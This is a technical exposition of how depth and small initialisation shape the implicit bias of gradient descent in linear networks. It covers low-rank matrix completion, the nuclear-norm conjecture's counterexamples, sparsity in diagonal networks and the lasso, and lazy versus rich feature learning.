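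They also compared these networks with the least-nuclear-norm solution. When many entries were observed, all the methods found the true matrix, so the results could not show whether the networks favoured low nuclear norm or low rank. With few observed entries, the networks had a higher nuclear norm, a lower effective rank and a smaller error than the least-nuclear-norm solution. Effective rank here is e^H, where H is the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0.01 has an effective rank of about 1.03. Shrinking the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.00025 lowered the effective rank for two-layer networks but made no visible difference for three-layer ones.

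*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports reconstruction errors of 0.864, 0.320 and 0.118 for one, two and three layers on a similar completion task. Low-rank solutions are also possible without depth. In *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks* (2023), a one-layer model trained with an explicit penalty and Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, recovered the exact rank of a 100×100 matrix of rank 10 at every sample size.

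Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, and it again led to the solution with the minimum nuclear norm. This left no role for depth, contrary to the experiments. They suspected that no single norm could describe the bias.

### A matrix whose norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2×2 matrix to confirm the suspicion that implicit regularisation does not always minimise a norm. The matrix's off-diagonal entries are 1, its lower-right entry is 0, and its upper-left entry, x, is missing. Every choice of x fits the data and gives a determinant of −1, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. They differ by |x|, so as |x| grows, the larger one grows without bound and the smaller one approaches 0.

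| Missing entry x | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, but the effective rank falls towards 1 only as x goes to infinity. On this problem, a preference for low norm therefore conflicts with a preference for low rank.

Gradient flow takes the route towards low rank if the end-to-end matrix has a positive determinant at the start. With two or more layers, the speed of a singular value vanishes as the value approaches zero, so no singular value reaches zero and the determinant keeps its sign. A positive determinant means that the product of the diagonal entries exceeds the product of the off-diagonal ones. As the network fits the data, the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0, so the missing entry has to grow without limit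 to keep its side of the inequality larger. If the loss is ℓ, no observed entry is off by more than √(2ℓ), so

|x| ≥ (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ).

The missing entry has an absolute value of at least 5.2 when the loss is 0.01, 69 when it is 0.0001 and 705 when it is 0.000001. Every norm of the matrix grows with this entry.

The theorem holds for any depth of two or more, under gradient flow with balanced layers. Random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, however small, give a positive determinant with probability one half. If the determinant starts negative, the missing entry need not grow. The theorem also describes what happens if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does go to zero only in the case of two layers whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, but in their experiments it did so at other depths too.

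The example still holds under small changes. If the observed zero is 0.01 instead, the least nuclear norm is still 2, but any solution with a positive determinant has a missing entry above 100. Even so, Razin and Cohen did not claim to have formally refuted the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which applies only when training approaches a finite limit, because training does not approach one in the original example.

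### Greedy low-rank learning

The refutation came from Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They compared gradient flow from tiny weights with a procedure they called greedy low-rank learning. For W = UUᵀ it works as follows:

1. Give U a single, tiny column and train until the gradient is zero.
2. If a higher rank could still reduce the loss, add another tiny column to U. Point it in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient.
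3. Train all the columns together until the gradient is zero again, and return to step 2.

Gradient flow on a full-size U behaves similarly. While W is near zero, its component along the top eigenvector grows faster than the others, as the strongest mode did when the data were complete, so W becomes almost rank one. If no rank-one matrix fits the data, training slows near a saddle, and the next direction to emerge is again the one that grows fastest.

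Li and colleagues proved this for the first phase, assuming that the largest eigenvalue of the negative gradient at zero is positive and unique. As the starting weights shrink, the path of gradient flow approaches that of the greedy procedure. If the greedy path ends at a rank-one matrix that minimises the loss, gradient flow ends there too. For later phases they had to assume that the path reaches each saddle with some component along the escape direction. They expect this to hold for typical problems but did not prove it, and the saddle-to-saddle conjecture of Jacot and colleagues has a similar gap. In tests on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 per cent of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

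The first phase was enough to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture. Take a symmetric 4×4 matrix whose only observed entries are a 1 in row 1, column 3, a 100 in row 1, column 4, a 100 in row 2, column 3, and their mirror images. The solution with the least nuclear norm has rank 2 and a norm of 400. Its first and last rows are (100, 1, 1, 100), and its middle rows are (1, 100, 100, 1). Another solution, vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), has rank 1 and a norm of 20,002. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from any full-rank start of this form converges to the rank-one matrix as the start shrinks to zero.

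The least-norm matrix predicts 1 for the entry in row 2, column 4, while the rank-one matrix predicts 10,000. Both fit the observations equally well, so which is better depends on where the data came from. Minimising the nuclear norm still gives the right answer when the measurements commute, and often when there are enough measurements that the minimum-norm and minimum-rank solutions are the same.

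The greedy procedure does not always find the lowest rank. Suppose the only observed entries of a 2×2 matrix are its diagonal entries, both equal to 1. The all-ones matrix fits them and has rank 1. When W = UUᵀ, each diagonal entry is the squared length of one row of U, so training lengthens the rows without changing their directions. The missing entry ends at the cosine of the angle between the two starting rows. If the rows start at right angles, the result is the identity matrix, which has rank 2, however small the initialisation. The theorem of Li and colleagues does not apply here because the two largest eigenvalues at zero are equal.

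### Three or more layers

*Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) calls training decoupled when separate groups of weights fit separate observations. With two layers, the ith diagonal entry depends only on row i of W₂ and column i of W₁, so observations on the diagonal share no weights. With three layers, they all share the middle matrix. Shin and Yun proved that, for observations in diagonal blocks, training is coupled in networks with three or more layers unless their weights start out diagonal. They also related coupling to convergence to rank one for a family of starting weights. The result agrees with simulations in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022), which observed only the diagonal of a 20×20 matrix. That problem has solutions of every rank from 1 to 20, but networks with three layers already strongly favoured low rank.

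A third layer also makes the starting scale less critical. If the single measurement in the earlier example becomes a + 0.9b = 1, the two entries grow at nearly equal rates. When both start at 10⁻⁶ again, two-layer training ends at about a = 0.81 and b = 0.21, which is not close to rank one. With three layers, b ends at about 0.0008. Further layers reduce b by smaller factors, to about 0.0001 with four layers and towards 0.00001 as depth grows. Li and colleagues showed more generally that when a rank-one matrix fits, the remainder in the other directions is proportional to α for three or more layers, but for two layers it shrinks only as a power of α whose exponent can be close to zero. This probably explains why a smaller starting scale helped only the two-layer networks in the experiments of Arora and colleagues.

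The proof of that result assumes that the layers start as multiples of the identity matrix, that some technical conditions hold and that the first phase solves the problem. Li and colleagues conjecture that the advantage continues through later phases, and their experiments on a rank-3 matrix support this. For general observations and random starting weights, no theorem in these papers guarantees a low-rank result at depth three or more. The singular-value equation holds at every depth but does not determine how the data affect the singular values, and Razin and Cohen's theorem covers one small family of problems. *Compressive Sensing*, written in 2026, still presents the low-rank bias in matrix recovery as something to expect by analogy with the simpler case of vectors.

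### Costs of the bias

A preference for low rank helps when the true matrix has low rank, but when the task changes it can reduce plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning from new data after earlier training. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* reports that a long first stage of training on a deficient task did more lasting damage to deeper networks, while a one-layer model was unaffected. In one experiment, the task switched from a matrix of rank 10 to one of rank 5. The singular-value equation suggests why this is hard for deeper networks. A network that has learned ten directions has to discard some of them, and the factor that makes small singular values grow slowly also makes them disappear slowly.

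Shin and Yun found the reverse when a network trains on a few entries and then on more, with deep networks avoiding the loss of plasticity because of their low-rank bias. Two-layer networks whose first stage was decoupled failed to reach low rank, even when the additional entries would have coupled the weights of a freshly initialised network. This fits the 2×2 example, where the rows of U are long and point in unrelated directions after the first stage, so the second stage no longer starts from small weights. The two studies suggest that the effect of depth depends on whether earlier training leaves directions that the new task does not need.

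Coupling between layers can also make it harder to learn new tasks. *Factor Imbalance and Plasticity Loss in Low-Rank Factorized Networks* found that nonlinear networks that store each weight matrix as a product of two narrow ones adapted less well to later tasks than networks with full matrices. Freezing one of the two factors kept the limit on rank but substantially changed how performance declined, so the limit alone cannot explain the decline. The paper links the decline to a mismatch between the factors, which resembles the difference between layers that gradient flow conserves in linear networks.

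In classification, low rank can reduce the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the others. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a model that treats the features entering the last few layers as free parameters, so those layers form a deep linear network. With ten classes and three layers, training often ended at a low-rank solution, even though the neural-collapse solution, in which each class contracts to a single point, had a clearly larger margin relative to the size of the scores. In a more symmetric setting with 16 classes, where the lowest rank training could reach was 4, the effective rank after long training fell steadily as layers were added.

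## How depth favours sparse solutions and selects input features

A preference for low rank cannot help when a network has a single output, because its end-to-end matrix is one row of coefficients, one for each input, and has rank at most 1 whatever the coefficients are. Depth can still influence which coefficients training produces. If the weight matrices are diagonal, small starting weights lead to sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are close to zero and the output depends on only a few inputs.

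### Separate weights for each input

In a diagonal linear network, each input has its own chain of weights to the output and shares none of them with the other inputs. With two layers, the coefficient of an input is a product of two weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, wrote the coefficient of input i as

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Writing each coefficient as u² − v² gives the same product in other coordinates, since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v). Every u and v starts at the same value α, so all the coefficients start at zero and can move in either direction.

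Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow is

duᵢ/dt = −2uᵢgᵢ,  dvᵢ/dt = 2vᵢgᵢ.

One weight grows exponentially while the other shrinks. If Sᵢ is the running total of −gᵢ since training began, then uᵢ = αe^(2Sᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(−2Sᵢ), so

βᵢ = α²(e^(4Sᵢ) − e^(−4Sᵢ)).

In a one-layer model trained from zero, βᵢ would equal Sᵢ. The diagonal network applies a steep function to the same kind of running total, which amplifies the differences between inputs.

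The formula also determines where training ends. Solving it for the running total gives 4Sᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), and the right-hand side is the derivative with respect to βᵢ of

Q(β) = Σ α²q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the vector of running totals is also a weighted sum of them, as is the gradient of Q at the end of training. Any two values of β that fit the data perfectly differ by a vector perpendicular to every training input. Q therefore has zero slope along the set of perfect fits at the point where training ends, and because Q is convex, that point minimises Q over the set. Woodworth and colleagues proved this for every starting scale α, provided that gradient flow reaches a perfect fit.

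### From one norm to the other

The shape of Q depends on α. When α is large, βᵢ/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so minimising Q means minimising the sum of squares. This gives the solution with the least Euclidean norm, which a one-layer model also reaches when trained from zero. When α is small, q(z) is close to |z|·ln|z|. The logarithm is about ln(1/α²) for every coefficient of ordinary size, so minimising Q means minimising the sum of absolute values.

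Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2, so the coefficients must satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. This is the single-measurement example from the previous section with the two entries swapped. The solution with the least Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the least sum of absolute values is (0, 1), which drops the first input. A unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of β₁, so using β₂ alone minimises the sum of absolute values. The Euclidean norm squares the coefficients, which penalises large ones disproportionately, so its minimum uses both inputs.

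| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 | 0.894 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | 1.127 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 | 0.957 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

The change matters most when only a few of many inputs are relevant. Woodworth and colleagues studied data with d independent Gaussian inputs, of which r affect the target. The solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values predicts well with a number of examples proportional to r·ln d, whereas the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm requires a number proportional to d. A diagonal network can fit the training data perfectly from any starting scale, but with few examples it predicts well only if that scale is small.

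In a one-layer model, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit whose weights are nearest to their starting values. The diagonal network does not generally follow this rule. Woodworth and colleagues worked out what the rule would imply there and found that it gives the same solutions as training at the two extremes of α, but different ones in between. It would approach the sparse solution at a much larger α than training does.

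### How small the start must be

Woodworth and colleagues found that a moderately large α brings the solution close to the least Euclidean norm, but getting close to the least sum of absolute values is harder. Their guarantee of coming within a factor of 1 + δ of that minimum requires an α that is exponentially small in d/δ. For the example above and a tolerance of 10 per cent, α would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although α = 0.22 is actually small enough. The condition is far stricter than an easy problem needs because it is sufficient for every problem.

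*Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) gives problem-dependent upper and lower bounds on the distance between the trained coefficients and the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, assuming that this solution is unique. Let ε = α^D be the starting scale of the coefficients in a network with D layers. The distance shrinks in proportion to ε^(1−ϱ) with two layers, where the constant ϱ depends on the problem, and in proportion to ε with three or more.

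The constant ϱ measures how close other solutions come to matching the sparse solution's total coefficient size. Any change to the coefficients that keeps the training predictions the same adds some total size to the coefficients that the sparse solution sets to zero, and may reduce the total size of the coefficients it uses. ϱ is the largest possible ratio of that reduction to that addition. It is always below 1, because otherwise the sparse solution would not be the only one with the smallest total size. In the example, the coefficients can change only along (2, −1), which adds 2 to the size of β₁ and takes 1 off the size of β₂. So ϱ is ½ and the error is proportional to √ε, which equals α. This matches the table, where β₁ is close to 0.1 when α is 0.1 and close to 0.01 when α is 0.01.

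When ϱ is close to 1, a two-layer network needs an extremely small initialisation scale ε. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires reducing ε by a factor of 100 when ϱ = ½, and by a factor of ten billion when ϱ = 0.9. The error on any one problem follows a power law in ε, but no single power works for all problems, which is why a guarantee covering all of them has to be so strict.

Adding a third layer removes ϱ from the exponent. It then affects only the constant, which for small ε is

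1/(1 − ϱ)^(D/(D−2)) − 1/(1 + ϱ)^(D/(D−2))

for each coefficient that should be zero, in the cases where Matt and Stöger's bounds are exact. In the example with ε = 10⁻⁶, the unwanted β₁ ends at 0.001 with two layers and at about 0.0000075 with three. The formula also accounts for the measurement a + 0.9b = 1 from the previous section, where ϱ is 0.9. The constant is roughly 1,000 for three layers, 100 for four and 10 for very deep networks, close to the leftovers found there from the same start. Further layers have another practical advantage, because a scale of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to weights of 0.001 with two layers and 0.1 with six.

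Matt and Stöger also ran simulations with 60 equations in 300 unknowns, where the true solution had five nonzero coefficients. Without noise in the targets, the error shrank at the predicted rates. With noise, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values used many more inputs, ϱ was close to 1, and two-layer networks approached that solution only slowly. At a noise level of 3 per cent, networks with three or more layers estimated the true coefficients about as well as directly minimising the sum of absolute values did, while two-layer networks did worse even at a scale of 10⁻⁷. These simulations computed the end point of gradient flow by an equivalent method instead of training the weights.

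Depth does not change the solution that training approaches, however, just as commuting measurements led to the least nuclear norm at every depth. Woodworth and colleagues proved this for coefficients of the form u^D − v^D whose weights all start equal. This surprised them because an explicit penalty on the squared weights would favour sparser solutions in deeper networks.

### Coefficients switch on one at a time

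The running totals explain why the solution is sparse. When α is small, a coefficient of size α²e^(4|Sᵢ|) stays near zero until |Sᵢ| approaches a threshold of ½·ln(1/α), after which a small further increase changes it a lot. In the example, S₂ is always twice S₁, so when β₂ reaches 1 and the error vanishes, S₁ is only halfway to the threshold and the first coefficient stays near zero.

With more data, several coefficients may need to become nonzero before the error vanishes. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the whole sequence for two layers. They measured time in units of ln(1/α) and let α go to zero. The path then becomes a series of jumps between saddles, and at each saddle the coefficients minimise the loss among all vectors that are zero in the same places. The path ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute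 values. The theorem needs only a mild condition on the data, which random continuous data satisfy with probability 1. It gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the approximation worsened quickly after each saddle.

*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022) was the first to prove convergence to a path of this kind, for a simpler version of the network. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) extends the idea to models that are nonlinear in the products of the weights, where each stage adds at most one nonzero coefficient, but it makes stronger assumptions about the path of training.

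Pesme and Flammarion showed that when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients are few and well separated in size, a coefficient of size b switches on at a time of about 1/b, so larger coefficients switch on earlier. Modes in a full linear network with small starting weights follow the same rule, with singular values in place of coefficients.

When inputs are correlated, a feature can switch on, switch off and return with the opposite sign. In one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples, the true coefficients are (−0.2, 2), and the network's coefficients move from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then (0, 1.6) and finally (−0.2, 2). The two inputs are positively correlated, so the first initially gets a positive coefficient as a proxy for the second. Once the second switches on, the first coefficient should become negative, but its running total must first travel from the positive threshold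 to the negative one. Until it does, the coefficient stays at zero.

The example also shows that an input that has been useful for a long time may switch on before one that has only just become more useful, because each running total carries over from one saddle to the next. The diagonal network therefore differs from orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method in statistics that adds whichever input would reduce the loss fastest at that moment. That method does not always find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Pesme and Flammarion learned after submitting their paper that researchers in compressed sensing had already proposed the network's sequence of steps as an algorithm for finding sparse solutions.

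### Training time and the lasso

The lasso is a widely used method of sparse regression that minimises the loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Weakening the penalty traces out the lasso path, from all coefficients at zero to a full fit. Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that a diagonal network's coefficients follow this path during training if they are averaged from the start, rather than taken at their current values.

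In the example, if we measure time so that the threshold for each running total is 1 and use half the squared error as the loss, S₂ grows at a rate of 4, so β₂ jumps from 0 to 1 at time ¼. The average of β₂ up to a later time t is 1 − 1/(4t). The lasso with a penalty of 1/t times the sum of absolute values has the solution (0, 1 − 1/(4t)), which equals the network's average coefficients. At t = ½, the average is (0, 0.5), although the network has already reached (0, 1).

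This agreement holds generally for squared error because the gradient at the average coefficients equals the average of the gradients. A nonzero coefficient keeps its running total at the threshold, and dividing that total by t gives the condition that defines the lasso solution. The argument fails when a coefficient returns to zero, because its average is still nonzero. Berthier rules this out in an exact theorem by assuming that each lasso coefficient, divided by the strength of the penalty, only increases or only decreases as the penalty weakens. Without that assumption, the average is only approximately optimal.

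Berthier tested the assumption on 1,000 random problems with three equations and four unknowns, and it held in 76 per cent of them. In the problems shown, the lasso objective of the averaged coefficients was within 4 per cent of the optimum, and about ten times closer when the assumption held. Stopping training early therefore works like a stronger sparsity penalty, but only for the averaged coefficients, which a practitioner would have to record during training.

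### When the starting weights are unequal

The results so far assume that every input starts with weights of the same size. With two layers, differences in initial size hardly matter if the weights are small enough, because the wait before a coefficient switches on grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With three layers, as in a full linear network, the wait is proportional to 1/α, so doubling an input's initial weights halves its wait, however small those weights are.

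In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with three or more layers. They compared each input to a runner whose speed is the correlation between the input and the current error, and whose distance depends on the relative sizes of the input's starting weights. The input with the shortest finishing time switches on first. In the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, training ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest weighted sum of absolute values. The weight for each coefficient is its distance, which can differ between positive and negative values.

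In the example β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, suppose a three-layer network starts with three nearly equal positive weights for each input, and the first input's weights are three times as large as the second's. The first input's weights then have a third of the distance to cover at half the speed, so they take two-thirds as long to grow. Training ends near (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), however small the initial weights are.

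Zhao and colleagues give an example with four inputs and two equations. Minimising the ordinary sum of absolute values selects inputs 3 and 4, while halving the penalty on the first coefficient gives an equally sparse solution that uses inputs 1 and 4. This limits what the result of Woodworth and colleagues implies for deeper networks, because randomly drawn starting weights are not equal. The new theorem also has limited practical reach, because it requires vanishing starting weights and infinitely small steps. To approximate these conditions, Zhao and colleagues started a simulation at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and used high-precision arithmetic. Large steps, noisy gradients and sharpness-aware training change the bias further, as a later section explains.

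### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Sparsity and low rank are equivalent in a diagonal matrix, whose rank is the number of nonzero entries on its diagonal. They can differ in other matrices. A 2×2 matrix with a single 1 in its upper-left corner has rank 1 and one nonzero entry. Rotating the input and output coordinates by 45 degrees gives a matrix with ½ in every entry (up to signs), which still has rank 1 but has no zeros. Unlike rank, sparsity depends on the coordinates used to write the linear map.

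A different layout of weights can favour sparsity in other coordinates. *The Implicit Bias of Depth: How Incremental Learning Drives Generalization* (2019) uses a known equivalence between diagonal networks and linear networks whose layers are circular convolutions, which apply the same filter at every position of a signal. Such a convolutional network becomes diagonal after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, so it favours coefficients made of a few frequencies. A single wave usually involves every position of the signal, so a solution with few frequencies may still use all the original inputs.

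The two biases do coincide for matrices when the measurements commute. Woodworth and colleagues showed that Q then applies to the spectrum of the matrix, so as the starting scale shrinks, the solution moves from the one with the smallest Euclidean norm of the entries to the one with the smallest nuclear norm. They also found that the size of the initial matrix is the wrong measure of scale in a wide network. With k hidden units and random weights of size α, each entry of the matrix is only about α²√k because the products of the two layers largely cancel, but the sums of squares that control how fast the weights grow are about α²k. These sums are about 1 at the boundary that Jacot and colleagues found for wide networks. For example, a network with 10,000 units and weights of 0.01 is at this boundary, even though the entries of its matrix start at only about 0.01.

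The coincidence breaks down when the measurements do not commute, as the counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture in the previous section showed.

### Comparison with full linear networks

Diagonal networks are popular partly because researchers hope that they can stand in for fully connected linear networks. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, compared the two for regression with a single output. They found that a diagonal network approaches the solution with the least Euclidean norm when its starting weights are large, whereas a fully connected linear network with balanced layers approaches it when its starting weights are small.

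The reason is in the first layer. In a full network, the gradient for each row of the first weight matrix is a multiple of the current error times the inputs. When the weights start near zero, the coefficients therefore stay close to the span of the training inputs, as in a one-layer model, and training ends near the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. A diagonal network keeps its off-diagonal weights at zero, which removes most entries of the gradient and allows the coefficients to leave the span of the inputs. For the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, a full network with small initial weights ends near (0.4, 0.8) and keeps both inputs.

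Lyu and Zhu derived the function that a balanced full network with L layers minimises among the perfect fits. If θ is the vector of coefficients and θ₀ its starting value, the function is

(L/(L+1))·‖θ‖^((L+1)/L) − θ·θ₀/‖θ₀‖^((L−1)/L).

The first term depends only on the length of θ, so it does not favour any coordinate. The second term pulls the solution towards the direction of θ₀, with strength ‖θ₀‖^(1/L). If θ₀ has length 10⁻⁶, this strength is 0.001 with two layers and 0.1 with six. Depth therefore makes a full network more sensitive to the direction of a very small initialisation, but never makes it prefer solutions that use few inputs.

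Their proposed substitute is a network whose weight matrices all have rank one. Gradient descent preserves this structure when a full network starts with weights of a suitable form, but it does not keep a full network's weights diagonal even if they start diagonal. In experiments with 40 examples and 100 inputs, 20 of which mattered, both rank-one and full networks trained from small starting weights came close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. That solution was far from the true coefficients, with a relative error of about one half or more.

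So the diagonal network is a poor guide to which solution a full linear network with a single output finds, but a better guide to the mechanism. In both networks, weights are multiplied together, training stalls for long periods near saddles, and the behaviour depends strongly on the starting scale. However, single inputs compete for growth in the diagonal network, while singular directions compete in the full one.

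### What the network selects

"Feature selection" here means only that training gives most of the network's inputs coefficients close to zero. These coefficients are not exactly zero at any nonzero starting scale, so strict selection requires choosing a cut-off.

The choice of input features depends on their units. In the example, dividing the second input by four doesn't change the relation between the inputs and the target, but it changes the equation to β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 2. The solution with the least sum of absolute values is now (2, 0), so the network drops the second input instead of the first.

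The selected inputs may not be the ones that generated the data. *Compressive Sensing* gives the exact condition for recovering every solution with at most s nonzero coefficients. For every nonzero change to the coefficients that leaves the training predictions unchanged, the absolute values of any s entries must sum to less than those of the rest. In the original example, the only such changes are multiples of (2, −1), so the condition holds for the second entry, since 1 is less than 2, but fails for the first. The network therefore finds the true coefficients if they are (0, 1), but if they are (2, 0), it fits the training example just as well and selects the wrong input. With many inputs, enough random measurements relative to s satisfy the condition with high probability.

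A diagonal network also cannot construct a feature missing from its inputs. It can select the parity of several bits only if that parity is already an input, as in the linear model of emergence that Nam and colleagues used.

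## What counts as feature learning in a linear network

In a full linear network, unlike a diagonal one, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and training can change the weights. Feature learning in a linear network therefore means that the data change which weighted sums the hidden layer computes. Researchers detect this in several ways, which do not always agree.

The most direct test of feature learning is whether the hidden representations change during training. In a network with two weight matrices, the hidden representation of an input x is the vector W₁x. Rotating all the hidden vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so researchers usually compare similarity matrices, which contain the dot products between the hidden vectors of different inputs.

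Another test is whether the neural tangent kernel changes during training. For two inputs, the kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the scalar network f(x) = w₂w₁x, it equals (w₁² + w₂²)xx′, where w₁² + w₂² is the factor that set the speed of learning in the first section. While the kernel stays constant, the network learns like a model that is linear in its weights. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) measures the change by the kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the kernels at two times. This distance ignores scale, so when the scalar network's weights (w₁, w₂) go from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the kernel grows a hundredfold but the distance stays at zero.

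The strictest test is whether the representation aligns with the target, meaning that the hidden layer places inputs with similar targets close together. A representation can change without passing this test, and it can become aligned even if the kernel hardly changes.

### One function, many representations

The four-item example from the section on staged learning shows how loosely a network's function constrains its hidden layer. Let M be the table of properties, with one column each for the canary, salmon, oak and rose, and give the network four hidden units. If the layers are balanced, so that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, then

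(W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = MᵀM.

The similarity matrix W₁ᵀW₁ is therefore the square root of MᵀM. The hidden vectors for canary and salmon have a cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.14 for canary and oak, so the hidden layer reflects the family tree.

A network with W₁ equal to the identity matrix and W₂ = M computes the same function. Each item has its own hidden unit, so the similarities between items are all zero. A third network could give the canary the hidden vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and the oak (1, 0, 0.1, 0), leaving the salmon and rose on separate units. Canary and oak then have a similarity of 0.995, and the output layer has to multiply the 0.1 difference by ten to produce their different outputs.

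Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the minimum loss, for any training data, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. If the weights only have to minimise the loss, almost any similarity matrix is possible. For a hierarchical task, they chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant. Requiring the smallest possible end-to-end matrix does not remove this freedom. The data determine the similarity matrix completely if the weights must also have the smallest sum of squares, or if the combined sum of squares of the hidden activations and output weights must be as small as possible. The balanced network above meets both conditions. Networks with the same similarity matrix can also compute different functions, since a hidden layer that copies its inputs can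 support any linear function.

This freedom makes it unclear why trained networks and brains so often develop representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues found that accuracy on new data doesn't require such representations, and neither does robustness to input noise, which depends only on the end-to-end matrix. Noise in the weights does favour them. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the extra loss in the four-item example is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, apart from an additive constant. The sum is 12.8 for the balanced network, 16 for the network with separate hidden units and 413 for the one that confuses canary with oak.

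The result also weakens the case for the common practice of comparing networks with each other or with brains by using linear regression to predict one system's hidden activity from another's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the quality of these predictions depended mainly on each network's class of solution, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. In other tests they rescaled, duplicated or added hidden units without changing the function, and these versions lost accuracy faster than the original when they added noise to the weights. A network's outputs alone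 therefore cannot show whether it has learned features.

### The size of the starting weights

Lazy training, unlike rich training, leaves the kernel almost unchanged. How the starting weights decide between them is easiest to see in a network with one input, p hidden units and one output. Let u be the product the network computes, s its target, and T the sum of all the squared weights. Gradient flow gives

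du/dt = T(s − u),  dT/dt = 4u(s − u),

so T² − 4u² stays constant. If the output starts at zero, T = √(T₀² + 4u²), where T₀ is the starting value. Since T is the neural tangent kernel here, training is lazy when T₀ is much larger than the target and rich when it is much smaller.

Nam and colleagues analyse a network of this kind whose weights all start at 1 or −1, with half the hidden units pushing the output up and the other half cancelling them. With 100 hidden units and a target of 1, training raises T from 200 to 200.01 and changes each weight by about 0.5 per cent. If the weights start at ±0.01 instead, T grows from 0.02 to 2. The helpful units' weights grow to 0.14 in magnitude and the opposing units' weights shrink to 0.0007, so the data determine which units matter.

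Because the ratio of T₀ to the target determines the regime, shrinking the target also makes training lazy. With weights of ±0.01 and a target of 0.001, T changes by only 0.5 per cent. Increasing the width can have the same effect. Theorists often divide the output of a wide network by √p to keep its size stable. With this scaling, weights of ±1 and a target of 1, the kernel changes by 0.5 per cent for 100 hidden units and 0.005 per cent for 10,000, because each unit's weights need to change less to fit the target.

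### Unequal layers

Small starting weights do not guarantee rich training, because one layer may be much larger than the other. *From Lazy to Rich* describes the imbalance by a single number λ, defined by

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI,

where I is the identity matrix. Gradient flow preserves λ, by the conservation law derived earlier. For a single mode with one weight per layer, the condition is w₂² − w₁² = λ, and since (w₁² + w₂²)² = λ² + 4u², the rate equation becomes

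du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(s − u).

This equation has the same form as the one for the wide network, with |λ| in place of T₀. As λ approaches zero, it becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u), which gives the S-shaped curve of staged learning. When |λ| is large, it approaches du/dt = |λ|(s − u), and every mode follows the exponential curve s(1 − e^(−|λ|t)), as in a one-layer model. The table shows when each of two modes reaches half its target, starting from u = 0.001.

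| λ | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 |

With λ = 10, the network learns both modes at almost the same time, mostly through the lighter layer.

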